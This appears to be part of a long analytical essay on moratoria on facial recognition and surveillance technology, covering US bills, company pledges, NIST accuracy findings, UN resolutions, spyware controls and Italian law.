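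Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley, all Democrats, proposed such a moratorium on 25 June 2020, two weeks after the companies' announcements. Their press release, quoted by IPVM (2020), presented the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act partly as a follow-up to the companies' pledges. The bill would have immediately stopped federal agencies from using the technology. It would also have withheld Byrne grants, a major source of federal money for local policing, from state and local forces that did not adopt a similar policy. Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020) noted that the bill had no time limit.

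The bill failed to advance, and its sponsors reintroduced it in June 2021, Biometric Update reported in *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*. Democrats controlled both chambers until January 2023, yet the bill never reached a vote, so Republican opposition cannot fully explain its failure. The sponsors tried again in March 2023, according to *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2023), from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office.

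By 2026 the sponsors were most concerned about immigration enforcement. ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had begun using facial recognition to identify people and check their citizenship. ICE does not let people opt out and keeps the data for 15 years, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group (EPIC, 2026). In February several of the same lawmakers introduced a narrower bill, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban the two agencies from acquiring or using the technology and require them to delete the data they had collected (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026).

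They reintroduced the full moratorium on 25 September 2026, the date on Markey's press release as carried by Targeted News Service. Under the bill, as described in IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026), federal agencies could not use systems that identify people by face, voice, gait or other permanent physical characteristics, and no federal money could be spent on buying or running them. States and local governments would have to adopt similar moratoria to receive certain grants. Courts could not admit information that an agency had collected in breach of the act. People whose biometric data an agency had used unlawfully could sue, and state attorneys general could also enforce the act.

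Only a later act of Congress could lift the prohibition. The 2020 text required that act to name who could use which system and for what purpose, set standards for handling the data, require audits and minimum accuracy rates, and protect due process, privacy and free speech. These detailed legal and technical conditions could guide a later Congress but not bind it, since a new majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. If the two chambers do not pass the 2026 bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

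### The companies that police were buying from

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft were never the main suppliers of facial recognition to American police. Amazon's best-known police customers were a sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, and the police in Orlando, Florida. The sheriff's office stopped using Rekognition after the announcement. Orlando had already ended its trial after 15 months, citing funding and facing complaints that the system did not work as intended.

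The Project On Government Oversight wrote in 2020 that at least one in four US police departments could already use facial recognition. It counted dozens of vendors, many of which sold only to law enforcement and so had little reason to join a pause that would destroy their business. Even if every vendor had stopped, government agencies could have written their own software or relied on the FBI's large system.

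The pledges had little reach, as the case of Robert Williams shows. Detroit police arrested Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit, after a face search by the Michigan State Police wrongly matched him. His story became public two weeks after the three announcements. The search software came from DataWorks Plus and used algorithms from Rank One Computing and the Japanese company NEC, none of which were among the companies that had made pledges.

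Clearview AI and NEC would not discuss their business plans with Consumer Reports in June 2020, but both defended facial recognition as useful when customers use it responsibly. Clearview lets police search billions of photographs copied from websites and social media. The company says US police had run almost a million searches by early 2023 and about two million by mid-2024. Clearview has an interest in looking popular, but government purchases also point to continued demand. ICE signed a $3.75 million contract with Clearview in September 2025.

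ICE and CBP officers scan people's faces with a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that uses NEC's technology, according to an inventory the Department of Homeland Security published in January 2026. The sponsors of the moratorium bill cited the app as a reason for reintroducing the bill.

The French company Idemia is less visible because much of its work is in identity documents. It makes driver's licences for most US states and supplies the machines that match travellers' faces to their documents at airport checkpoints. A company that later became part of Idemia provided face matching for the FBI's system.

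Federal use continued on a large scale. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had run about 60,000 searches on outside facial recognition services before requiring any staff training in the technology.

The pledges seem to have changed the market little, and none of this proves that they led police to switch suppliers. Most departments had no supplier to switch from, and Clearview was growing quickly before June 2020. Clearview also supplies the images to search, whereas Rekognition's customers provide their own.

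### The defence that the pledges changed norms

Supporters can still argue that the pledges mattered as an admission. POGO considered it significant that companies selling the technology were "finally acknowledging" problems serious enough to need regulation. That made it harder for a police chief or rival vendor to dismiss critics as people who did not understand the software, and lawmakers immediately used the admission in presenting their bill. Amazon and Microsoft have also kept restrictions in place for more than six years, long after the protests ended, and Microsoft has extended its restrictions to new products and to police in other countries.

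The timing weakens part of this argument, because the norm was forming before June 2020. In 2018 Google declined to sell general-purpose facial recognition through its cloud service. In 2019 San Francisco banned its own agencies from using the technology, and Smith described turning down a Californian police force. Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, agreed that year not to put face matching on them. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports said the three companies "got dragged kicking and screaming to this moment". He still called it a win, but did not think public shaming could regulate an industry for long.

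The companies that mattered most to police did not adopt the norm either. Clearview, NEC and Idemia kept selling them facial recognition, and Axon's restraint has weakened. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that check faces against a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Reluctance to combine facial recognition with body cameras had been one of the industry's more widely shared positions.

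The pledges may have had more effect on price. Washington County had paid only around ten dollars a month to run Rekognition on its booking photographs. If Amazon, with its reputation and sales force, had kept selling at that price, many small departments that could not afford a specialist system might have signed up. Preventing this is a plausible benefit of the moratorium, but outsiders cannot estimate its size without the list of past police customers that POGO asked Amazon to disclose.

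## The UN human rights chief's call of 2021 and its conditions

On 15 September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on governments to pause high-risk AI, especially systems that recognize people's faces and bodies in public. She listed the safeguards that had to be in place before the pause could end, whereas Microsoft, fifteen months earlier, had promised to wait for a national law "grounded in human rights" without saying what the law should contain.

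The list is in *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report by her office, OHCHR. The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 UN member states, had asked for a study of how AI affects privacy. Most of the report's advice concerns ordinary regulation, such as data protection laws, impact assessments and remedies for victims. Only two of the formal recommendations, in paragraphs 59(c) and 59(d), call for a moratorium.

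### A broad pause and a narrow one

In paragraph 59(c) Bachelet asked states to ban AI applications that nobody can operate in compliance with international human rights law. For other systems that carry a high risk to human rights, she asked for moratoriums on sale and use "unless and until adequate safeguards to protect human rights are in place".

It is often unclear whether a system should face the ban, the pause or neither. OHCHR's two examples for the ban were social scoring of individuals by governments and software that sorts people into groups on grounds that discrimination law prohibits. It did not list the high-risk systems, but it named sectors where regulation should come first, including policing, welfare, employment, health care, education and finance. A strict reader could therefore extend the pause to hiring software or a hospital's diagnostic tool.

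Emotion recognition means guessing people's feelings from their facial expressions. OHCHR found that it lacks a solid scientific basis and endangers several rights when officials use it to choose whom to stop or to judge whether a suspect is lying. The recommendations, however, do not mention it.

The word "adequate" is just as open to interpretation. A government with a general data protection law could call its safeguards adequate for every system on the market.

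Paragraph 59(d) is much more precise. It covers the use of remote biometric recognition in public spaces, which includes recognising people by their voice or walk as well as their face. It arguably also covers police searches of recorded street footage, because it is not limited to live cameras. It does not mention sales, but paragraph 59(c) presumably covers those, because OHCHR elsewhere describes live facial recognition as potentially high-risk.

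The reason given for pausing is that assessing and addressing risks can take time (paragraph 45). Bachelet said at the launch that the world could not keep "playing catch-up" by allowing AI with few limits and dealing with the consequences later. UN News reported that her colleague Tim Engelhardt did not expect a solution within the coming year but wanted governments to take the first steps immediately.

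Paragraph 45 also contains a stricter test, under which states should pause technology such as live facial recognition "until it is ensured that their use cannot violate human rights". No police equipment could pass this test if taken literally, because an officer can use any equipment, even a notebook, to violate someone's rights. A government that wanted to follow Bachelet's advice would therefore do better to use the list in paragraph 59(d).

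### Eight conditions

Under paragraph 59(d), the authorities must demonstrate three things and governments must implement five measures. Bachelet took the five measures from paragraph 53(j) of OHCHR's *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights* (2020), where she had proposed them for facial recognition at protests.

| Condition | Kind | Evidence that could meet it |
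|---|---|---|
| Compliance with privacy and data protection standards | Legal-procedural | An audit of how the system handles data |
| No significant accuracy issues | Technical | Test results, though at no stated error rate |
| No discriminatory impacts | Partly technical | Error rates for each group, and records of whom police watch and stop |
| Human rights due diligence before and during use | Legal-procedural | Impact assessments, repeated over time |
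| Effective, independent and impartial oversight | Legal-procedural | A regulator with powers and a budget |
| Strict privacy and data protection laws | Legal-procedural | A statute that covers the numerical templates made from faces |
| Transparency | Legal-procedural | Public consultation, and published details of purchases, suppliers and accuracy |
| Due diligence by private suppliers | Mostly legal-procedural | Contract terms, including requirements for the product's design |

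Six of the eight conditions are wholly or mainly legal-procedural safeguards. Only accuracy is a purely technical matter.

Some of the legal conditions are weaker than they look. Governments need only "consider" requiring police to get an independent body's approval before using facial recognition, a provision OHCHR wrote with protests in mind. Governments also need only "request" that suppliers carry out due diligence. The authorities' own due diligence must continue for as long as they use the system, so they can only have started it by the time the pause ends. If they later stop, no clause reinstates the moratorium.

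OHCHR says the pause should last "at least until" the authorities and the government have met the eight conditions, so a government could keep it even after meeting them all. OHCHR also requires any interference with privacy to be necessary, proportionate and the least intrusive option available. Police who met all eight conditions would still have to justify, for example, scanning everyone in a square to find one shoplifter.

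### No number, no judge and no date

Bachelet set no maximum error rate. She used the word "significant," which lets each government decide how many mistakes to tolerate. A legislature can set a numerical standard, as Virginia's later did.

The requirement that authorities show "the absence of significant accuracy issues and discriminatory impacts" can be read in two ways. UN News applied "significant" to both, which would let a government resume using the technology despite small differences between groups. On the stricter reading, "significant" applies only to accuracy issues, so any discriminatory impact would keep the pause in place.

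Bachelet put the burden of proof on "the authorities responsible", which most naturally means the police forces and ministries that run the systems. This is the precautionary approach. But she named no body to assess their evidence and lift the moratorium, so a police force could end up deciding for itself whether it had met the conditions.

The same report describes bodies that could have decided when to end the moratorium. OHCHR wanted independent data protection regulators with real enforcement powers and enough money, and suggested that equality bodies, consumer agencies and human rights institutions help oversee AI. But it did not give any of them that decision, and it set no expiry or review date for the moratorium.

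Much of the call's vagueness is defensible. Bachelet was addressing nearly 200 governments with different courts, regulators and police forces. An error rate that suits a passport gate, where an official can correct mistakes, may be far too high for a crowded street. Software also improves, so a limit chosen in 2021 would soon have been too lenient. These arguments explain why she set no maximum error rate better than they explain why she did not say who should decide whether the conditions had been met. She could have asked each state to appoint an independent body to decide, without specifying which one.

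### Is facial recognition accurate enough?

The best-known evidence of bias in 2021 came from tests of software that classifies faces as male or female, not from tests of facial recognition itself. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' classifiers on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. No product misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

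OHCHR cited the study in 2020 as evidence that facial recognition is less accurate for dark-skinned people and women. The results gave good reason to suspect this but did not prove it, because software can misjudge a woman's sex and still match her to the right photograph.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, provided direct evidence. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers. They distinguished misses, where the software fails to link two photographs of the same person, from false matches, where it links photographs of two different people, which is the danger for someone walking past a police camera.

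False matches were more common among women, East Asians, Africans, the old and the very young, according to a summary in *Face Recognition*, slides from a June 2026 talk (Grother, 2026). The gaps varied greatly between algorithms.

Facial recognition has since become much better at finding the right person. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people and searched for it using other photographs of himself. Algorithms from about 2023 gave strong first-place matches even from pictures of him in sunglasses or with his head turned 60 degrees. By 2026 a picture in full profile was enough. He now expects a search to succeed every time if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, and the photographs are reasonably good, unaltered and not too old. He makes exceptions for difficulties such as twins and differences between demographic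 groups.

False match rates still vary greatly between demographic groups. Grother cites a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics. It falsely matched pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons and pairs of Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72, more than 200 times as often.

Both figures use the same threshold, the similarity score above which the software declares a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more misses. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a system usually has one threshold for everybody because it cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the picture. An operator can therefore protect the group with the most false matches only by accepting more misses for everyone or by buying a different algorithm.

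The gap in false alarm rates between groups depends heavily on the algorithm. NIST compared about 858,000 visa-style photographs with a database of border photographs of some 350,000 people. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database produced false alarms about 200 times as often as searches for European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

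The 200-fold gap is partly due to the database, which contained more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women and so offered more chances of a false match. But West African women had a false alarm rate 19 times that of European women even though the database held fewer than half as many West African women, so the number of women in the database cannot explain that difference. NIST warns that its rates do not apply to other databases.

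These gaps appear even with excellent photographs. One possible cause, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, is too few faces from a particular group in the training data. Grother points out that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits that explanation and suggests developers can narrow the gaps.

Whether facial recognition meets the accuracy condition therefore depends on the product. A government that lifted a general moratorium because one product had done well would also allow products that had done badly. It could instead approve products one at a time, but it would then be running a licensing scheme. NIST does not certify products, so the government would also have to set its own pass mark.

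### From error rates to false alarms

A pass mark would have to cover more than an algorithm's error rate, because the chance of a false alarm also depends on the size of the watchlist. If the software makes a false match in a fraction *f* of comparisons and the watchlist contains *N* people, the chance that an innocent passer-by triggers at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. When this chance is small, it is close to *N* × *f*.

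Grother applies this to a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, using software that makes one false match in a million comparisons. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering an alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms. With 50,000 names on the list, the same software would produce nearly 500. Some algorithms keep a roughly constant false alarm rate as the list grows, but a buyer would have to test for that.

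The make-up of the watchlist also affects who is falsely matched. In another of Grother's examples, a list contains 20,000 people from one group, whose members the software confuses with each other once in 100,000 comparisons, and 80,000 from a second group, for whom the rate is once in 10 million. If police scan 1,000 innocent people from each group, they get about 200 false alarms for the first group and eight for the second. The first group makes up a fifth of the list but gets 96 per cent of the false alarms.

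Street cameras cause further errors because faces in a crowd are often small, blurred or turned away. NIST measures many of its false match rates on posed portraits instead. Grother names low resolution and demographic differences as technical causes of false alarms in live identification. To show that its system had no significant accuracy issues, a police force would have to test its own software with its own cameras and watchlist. It could do much of this testing with volunteers during a moratorium, but a trial on passers-by would be the use that Bachelet wanted to stop.

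### What better accuracy leaves unresolved

Facial recognition software that never made a mistake would meet the accuracy condition and remove false matches as a source of discrimination. But police could still put most of their cameras in a few neighbourhoods, or fill the watchlist mainly with people from one minority, and the correct matches would then fall mostly on that group. Governments would also still need to pass a data protection law, fund a regulator and consult the public.

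At the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, facial recognition errors combined with decisions about where to use the technology and how to act on a match. The company used it to look for shoplifters, and staff confronted wrongly matched customers, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods. Federal regulators barred Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

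The Federation of American Scientists had also found at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Porcha Woodruff, arrested after a false match, was eight months pregnant and spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Either a better algorithm or a rule requiring officers to check matches against other evidence before an arrest might have spared her.

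Better accuracy can strengthen the privacy objection, even though it means fewer innocent people are detained. OHCHR worried that remote recognition lets authorities identify and track people systematically, which makes it harder to live unobserved and discourages people from speaking out, gathering or moving freely. A camera network that recognizes every face it scans is much more useful for following a government's critics around a city than one that misses half of them, so people's privacy depends more on the legal limits on a system's use as the system improves.

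A country with a strict statute and a well-funded regulator could still fail the accuracy condition if its police had not updated their software. Grother warns against keeping old algorithms in service. He compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while products from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly.

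## Why the UN call and others like it did not become binding

Bachelet's report could not oblige any government to pause a technology. States would have had to write her moratorium into a treaty or their own laws to make it a legal duty. They often prepare for that by first endorsing an idea in a resolution. Over the next four years, UN members adopted some of her wording, including the demand to stop risky systems until adequate safeguards exist. But they did not call this a moratorium or adopt her eight conditions, and they asked nobody to check whether governments complied.

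### Six resolutions, 2021 to 2025

A UN resolution has a preamble, where members give their reasons, and numbered paragraphs, where they set out what they want done. The resolutions described here create no legal duties, so their political force depends on which verbs members choose and whether they put them in the preamble or the numbered paragraphs.

On 7 October 2021, three weeks after Bachelet's launch, the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 48/4, *Right to privacy in the digital age*. The resolution welcomed her office's work but only noted its reports "with interest". It called on states to ensure that facial recognition does not "enable arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", and not to use surveillance technology in ways that breach human rights obligations.

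International law already prohibited both. Under Bachelet's proposal, police would have had to show that a system was acceptable before using it in public. Resolution 48/4 let them use it unless the surveillance was unlawful, which usually becomes clear only after someone complains. States had only three weeks to negotiate a new idea, so its omission from the resolution is weak evidence that they had rejected it. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, immediately urged the Council to ban technologies that cannot comply with human rights law.

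The omission is harder to excuse in resolution 53/29, the UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023). Campaigners had asked negotiators to recommend halting or banning AI that is incompatible with human rights law, as Bachelet had. In July 2023 members settled for a line in the preamble stressing that "certain applications of artificial intelligence present an unacceptable risk to human rights". They did not identify the applications or ask anyone to stop using them. Global Partners Digital, which had lobbied for the recommendation, calls the compromise a "weakened version" in *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023).

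That October, members of the UN Human Rights Council moved a criticism of facial recognition into the numbered paragraphs of resolution 54/21, the Council's second *Right to privacy in the digital age* (2023). They stressed that remote biometric surveillance raises "serious concerns with regard to their proportionality". Their request to states on the issue was almost word for word the one they had made in 2021.

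The larger change came two months later in New York, when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/213, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023), without a vote. The Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI that nobody can operate in line with international human rights law, as well as AI that poses "undue risks" to human rights. States were to do so "unless and until the adequate safeguards" were in place. This is in effect a conditional moratorium, though the resolution does not use that term.

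The Assembly's version was still looser than Bachelet's. It covered only the use of systems, while she had wanted to halt sales too. It referred to "undue" risk where she had written "high risk", and a government that has decided to take a risk will rarely consider it undue. She had also kept the ban on systems that can never comply separate from the pause on those that might. The Assembly combined the two, so on a literal reading, safeguards could make it acceptable to use a system that is impossible to operate lawfully. The Assembly did not mention facial recognition.

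In March 2024 the United States led a resolution on AI, 78/265, which more than 120 other countries backed (UN News, 2024). *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024) repeats "refrain from or cease" but omits "unless and until". Without an end point, the request is on paper closer to a ban than a pause, but it no longer makes safeguards a condition for resuming. The resolution also covers only the "non-military domain". In Derechos Digitales' *Finding the good in the first UN General Assembly resolution*, nine civil society groups praised the request to stop but objected to the military exclusion, partly because nobody had defined where civilian AI ends.

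The UN Human Rights Council restored the missing condition on 4 April 2025 in resolution 58/23, *Human rights defenders and new and emerging technologies*. It also extended the request from the "use" of risky technologies to their "use or transfer" and named spyware as an example. In a separate paragraph, it called on states to ensure that facial recognition and other biometric technologies "are not used by public and private actors for mass surveillance". No UN resolution had gone that far before, according to ARTICLE 19's *UN new resolution on human rights defenders*.

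The paragraph on mass surveillance sets no condition for lifting the restriction, so it is closer to a ban. But the Council did not define mass surveillance. To find 50 wanted people, a street camera's software has to scan everyone who passes. ARTICLE 19 counts such cameras in streets, shopping centres and subways as mass surveillance, but police could argue that they are targeted because they are looking only for those 50.

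Negotiators took 12 informal sessions to agree on resolution 58/23, according to *HRC58*, an account by ISHR, a Geneva group that supports human rights defenders. Forum Menschenrechte's *FMR Bericht zur 58. Tagung des UN MRR* (2025) records that Russia proposed three amendments with China's support. Negotiators dropped an explicit reference to governments that harass critics abroad but kept the biometric paragraph.

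| Text | What states should stop | Until when | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelet's report, September 2021 | Sale and use of high-risk AI | Adequate safeguards exist | Moratorium in public spaces, with eight conditions |
| Council 48/4, October 2021 | Surveillance that breaches human rights obligations | No condition | Must not enable unlawful surveillance |
| Council 53/29, July 2023 | Nothing | No condition | A serious risk without safeguards |
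| Council 54/21, October 2023 | Surveillance that breaches human rights obligations | No condition | "Serious concerns" about proportionality |
| Assembly 78/213, December 2023 | Use of AI that cannot comply or poses undue risks | Adequate safeguards exist | Not mentioned |
| Assembly 78/265, March 2024 | The same, outside the military | No condition | Not mentioned |
| Council 58/23, April 2025 | Use or transfer of such technologies, including spyware | Adequate safeguards exist | Not for mass surveillance |

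### The call to pause the spyware trade

Two years before Bachelet's report, David Kaye, the UN's Special Rapporteur (independent expert) on freedom of expression, had asked for a similar pause on commercial surveillance tools. His main concern was spyware, which secretly gives an outsider access to someone's phone or computer. In his 2019 report to the UN Human Rights Council, *Surveillance and human rights*, he described how people in Mexico who were reporting on corruption and the drug trade received text messages with links that installed Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Researchers at Citizen Lab in Toronto had identified the use of Pegasus against people in 45 countries.

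Kaye wanted an immediate moratorium on the global sale and transfer of such tools until "rigorous human rights safeguards" were in place. His detailed recommendation to states, quoted in the export-control journal WorldECR (2019), also covered use and servicing. Suppliers keep updating their products and training customers after a sale, so ending that support would gradually make the tools governments already have less useful.

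Kaye's list of surveillance tools included facial recognition, but a pause on international sales would not stop a government from using tools made in its own country. He noted that Chinese companies, some of them state-owned, appeared to make much of the equipment their government used to track Uighurs. Other governments write their own hacking tools, so the moratorium would have most affected those that have to buy them.

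Like Bachelet, Kaye did not say who would decide when to lift the moratorium, and the obvious candidates had conflicts of interest. He described governments and surveillance companies as "close collaborators" whose staff move between the two sectors. He also cited allegations that industry lobbying had weakened European export controls. As Special Rapporteur, he said in *UN expert calls for immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use* (2019) that surveillance tools were not subject to "any effective global or national control".

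Interest in a moratorium rose in July 2021, when a group of news organisations and Amnesty International published an investigation into Pegasus. Several UN experts repeated Kaye's call the next month, and Costa Rica endorsed it in April 2022. Larger governments preferred to restrict particular suppliers or sales. In November 2021 the United States barred American companies from supplying NSO Group without a licence, and new European Union rules let authorities require licences for exports of surveillance tools that might be used for repression. In March 2023 President Biden ordered federal agencies not to use commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had used to abuse human rights.

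Unlike Kaye's moratorium, these measures were binding, but they left governments free to buy from suppliers they considered acceptable. In September 2024 the American immigration agency ICE signed a contract with Paragon, another spyware company founded in Israel. Officials paused the contract to review whether it complied with Biden's order, then let it proceed in August 2025.

The European Parliament came closer to a workable pause in June 2023, when it proposed conditions for lifting one and a body to check them. It recommended allowing spyware only in member states that met four conditions by the end of that year, including full investigations of past abuse and laws that complied with European court standards. It asked the European Commission to judge whether they had done so. But the recommendation was not binding, and the Commission could not order a national intelligence service to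 stop using spyware.

### A treaty duty to consider a moratorium

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the one treaty in this history that mentions moratoria, but Article 16 requires each party only to "assess" the need for a moratorium or ban, and only for uses of AI that "it considers" incompatible with the convention's values.

The convention's "shall" creates a legal duty, but only to assess. If a government concludes that live facial recognition at protests is incompatible with human rights, it must consider a moratorium, though it could decide that better police training is enough. A government that never reaches that conclusion does not have to assess anything. UN members had chosen a stronger verb, "cease", but their call created no legal duty.

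The clause could still be useful in domestic politics, because an opposition party or a national human rights institution could ask a minister whether the government had made the assessment and what it found. Other paragraphs of Article 16 are more demanding, because they require parties to adopt measures to identify and reduce the risks of AI systems throughout their use.

Article 3 lets parties exclude much of the surveillance that worried Kaye. They need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence. A government may apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or deal with the risks they pose in some other way. The duty to consider a moratorium would normally cover ordinary policing but not an intelligence service's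 spyware or facial recognition.

In October 2026 the convention was still four ratifications short of entering into force. It cannot enter into force until at least three months after the last of these, so the earliest possible date is February 2027. Parties will then report to a conference of their own representatives, first within two years and periodically after that. The convention has no court or complaints procedure of its own.

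### Why governments kept the commitment soft

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, 2000) describes three dimensions of international law. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds states, precision is how clearly it defines what they must do, and delegation is how far states let a third party interpret and apply it. Law is hard when it is strong on all three and becomes softer as any of them weakens.

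Bachelet's eight conditions were fairly precise, but states had no legal duty to follow them and no outside body had the authority to interpret or enforce them. UN members then removed most of the precise wording. The Council of Europe introduced binding obligations but left each party to judge its own uses of AI.

The High Commissioner's report was not binding because she can only make recommendations. The General Assembly created her office to promote human rights, advise governments and report on them, and gave it no power to legislate. The Human Rights Council cannot legislate either. These limits do not explain why governments with the power to make binding law chose not to use it.

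A treaty binds only the states that join it, and here those states would be restraining their own police and intelligence services. The sponsors of resolution 58/23 included Germany, Hungary, Mexico, Poland and Spain, whose authorities had all acquired Pegasus. They could back a request to stop using spyware that poses "undue risks" because each would decide for itself whether its own use posed such risks.

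Abbott and Snidal predict this reluctance. They argue that states give up the most sovereignty when binding agreements affect relations between a state and its own citizens, as rules on police surveillance do. India expressed the concern openly in November 2025. In *Explanation of Position on the resolution "Promotion and protection of human rights"*, its diplomat Bhavika Mangalanandan (2025) objected to the condemnation of internet shutdowns and said that UN bodies "should not overlook the mandates of national legislation".

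Andrew Guzman and Timothy Meyer offer a different explanation in *International Soft Law* (2010). When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation or suffers retaliation, but the other parties gain less than it loses. States that expect some violations may therefore prefer a less binding promise. A government that cannot be sure its intelligence service will never misuse spyware has good reason to avoid a treaty on spyware. The theory fits this case well, though it is hard to test because governments rarely admit that they expect to break a rule.

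The campaign against driftnets had help from a powerful government that did not depend on the fleets it threatened with sanctions. No comparable outsider has tried to enforce a pause on surveillance technology. The United States has punished some spyware companies, but its own agencies buy surveillance tools.

Security exemptions remove some of the most intrusive uses even from the soft commitments. The General Assembly excluded military AI, the Council of Europe excluded defence and most national security work, and the EU AI Act excludes military and national security uses. Governments argue, fairly, that public discussion of an intelligence tool can make it useless. But a moratorium depends on someone examining the evidence for safeguards, and a government can prevent that by keeping the tool secret.

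Vague conditions helped states agree. A government that trusts its courts and one that has no data protection law can both accept "adequate safeguards". Abbott and Snidal defend such vagueness when states are still learning about a problem, because a precise rule might soon prove wrong. UN members could still have asked each government to list the systems it had judged too risky, but they did not.

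Without such a list, a monitor would have had little to check, and UN members did not appoint one. In resolution 58/23 they asked the High Commissioner's office to hold three regional workshops and report on risks and good practice. Privacy International's *Submission on the protection of human rights defenders in the digital age* was one contribution to that report. UN Press reported that in 2025 the General Assembly also agreed to set up a global dialogue on AI governance and a panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities. The panel could supply evidence for a future pause, but its job is to assess AI in general rather than to inspect the systems governments use.

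Rivalry between states has grown since the General Assembly's first AI resolution in 2024. In 2025 members negotiated an update to resolution 78/213, and the diplomats leading the talks planned to add safeguards against the misuse of facial recognition, according to Derechos Digitales (2025). The 2023 version had passed without a vote, but a committee of the Assembly approved the update by 169 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions. The United States, Argentina and Paraguay voted against it, according to *UN General Assembly expands global censorship* by C-Fam, a conservative campaign group that opposed the resolution. An American diplomat objected to a "centralized globalized model" for regulating AI. The United States also voted against a separate resolution on military AI, explaining that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

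American opposition makes a worldwide treaty unlikely for now, but it cannot explain why earlier commitments were just as soft, since the United States joined the consensus in 2023 and led the 2024 resolution. The 169 governments that voted yes in 2025 could still have paused risky systems at home or agreed a treaty among themselves. Their own use of the technology, and their wish to keep judging it for themselves, probably mattered more than the three votes against.

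### Does soft law prepare binding law?

Defenders of UN resolutions reply that binding law often starts as a non-binding text. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 created no treaty obligations, but governments later turned much of it into two binding covenants, which took effect in 1976. ARTICLE 19 accepts that resolutions do not bind states but argues that they carry "significant normative weight". Campaigners can also quote a government's own commitment back to it.

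The history of the wording partly supports this argument. Resolution 48/4 did not include Bachelet's phrase "unless and until adequate safeguards", but a General Assembly resolution did two years later. The phrase disappeared in 2024 and returned in 2025 with spyware and transfers added. Each time, negotiators could point to language that governments had already accepted. If states had simply rejected the proposal, it would not have come back in a broader form.

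There is much less evidence that resolutions led to binding rules. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, five months before Bachelet's report, so the report cannot have prompted the proposal, though it may have helped those who wanted stricter limits. The American restrictions on spyware came more than two years after Kaye's call but soon after the Pegasus revelations, which are the more likely cause. ARTICLE 19 did not regard resolution 58/23 as the spyware moratorium it wanted, since it asked for future resolutions to recognise the need for one.

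Five years is also a short time compared with the 28 years the two covenants took. But surveillance systems spread faster than that, and a slow path to binding law defeats the purpose of a moratorium, which is to stop harm while the rules are written. The talks on autonomous weapons have lasted more than twelve years without producing a treaty.

Soft law can also influence how courts read treaties that already bind states. Guzman and Meyer compare this to common law, because an international body's non-binding interpretation can change what others expect a binding rule to require. Bachelet's report interprets the right to privacy, which more than 170 states have accepted in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A judge who adopted her reading could restrict facial recognition without a new treaty.

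The European Court of Human Rights has shown that an existing treaty can restrict the use of facial recognition. Moscow police arrested Nikolay Glukhin in 2019 after he travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a protester, and they appear to have used facial recognition to find him. In July 2023 the court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The ruling was binding, but Glukhin had to bring the case himself, and the ruling came almost four years after his arrest. By then the Council of Europe had expelled Russia, which no longer carried out the court's judgments.

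## Facial recognition moratoria written into law in Italy and the United States

Italy's parliament wrote a pause on facial recognition into law in December 2021, less than three months after Bachelet's call. California, New York, Vermont and Virginia had already passed restrictions. The laws differed most in how they could end. California set an end date, New York let an official decide, and Vermont and Virginia required a new act of the legislature. Italy's pause would end when a new law took effect or on a fixed date, whichever came first.

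### Italy pauses facial recognition, with an exception for police

Italy's Law 205 of 2021 suspended the installation and use of video surveillance with facial recognition in public places and places open to the public, such as shops. It applied to companies and public authorities, and violators risked a fine. The suspension would last until a law governing the subject took effect, or until 31 December 2023 at the latest. Parliament wanted that law to respect proportionality and to set conditions and guarantees, but did not specify them, so even a permissive law could have ended the suspension.

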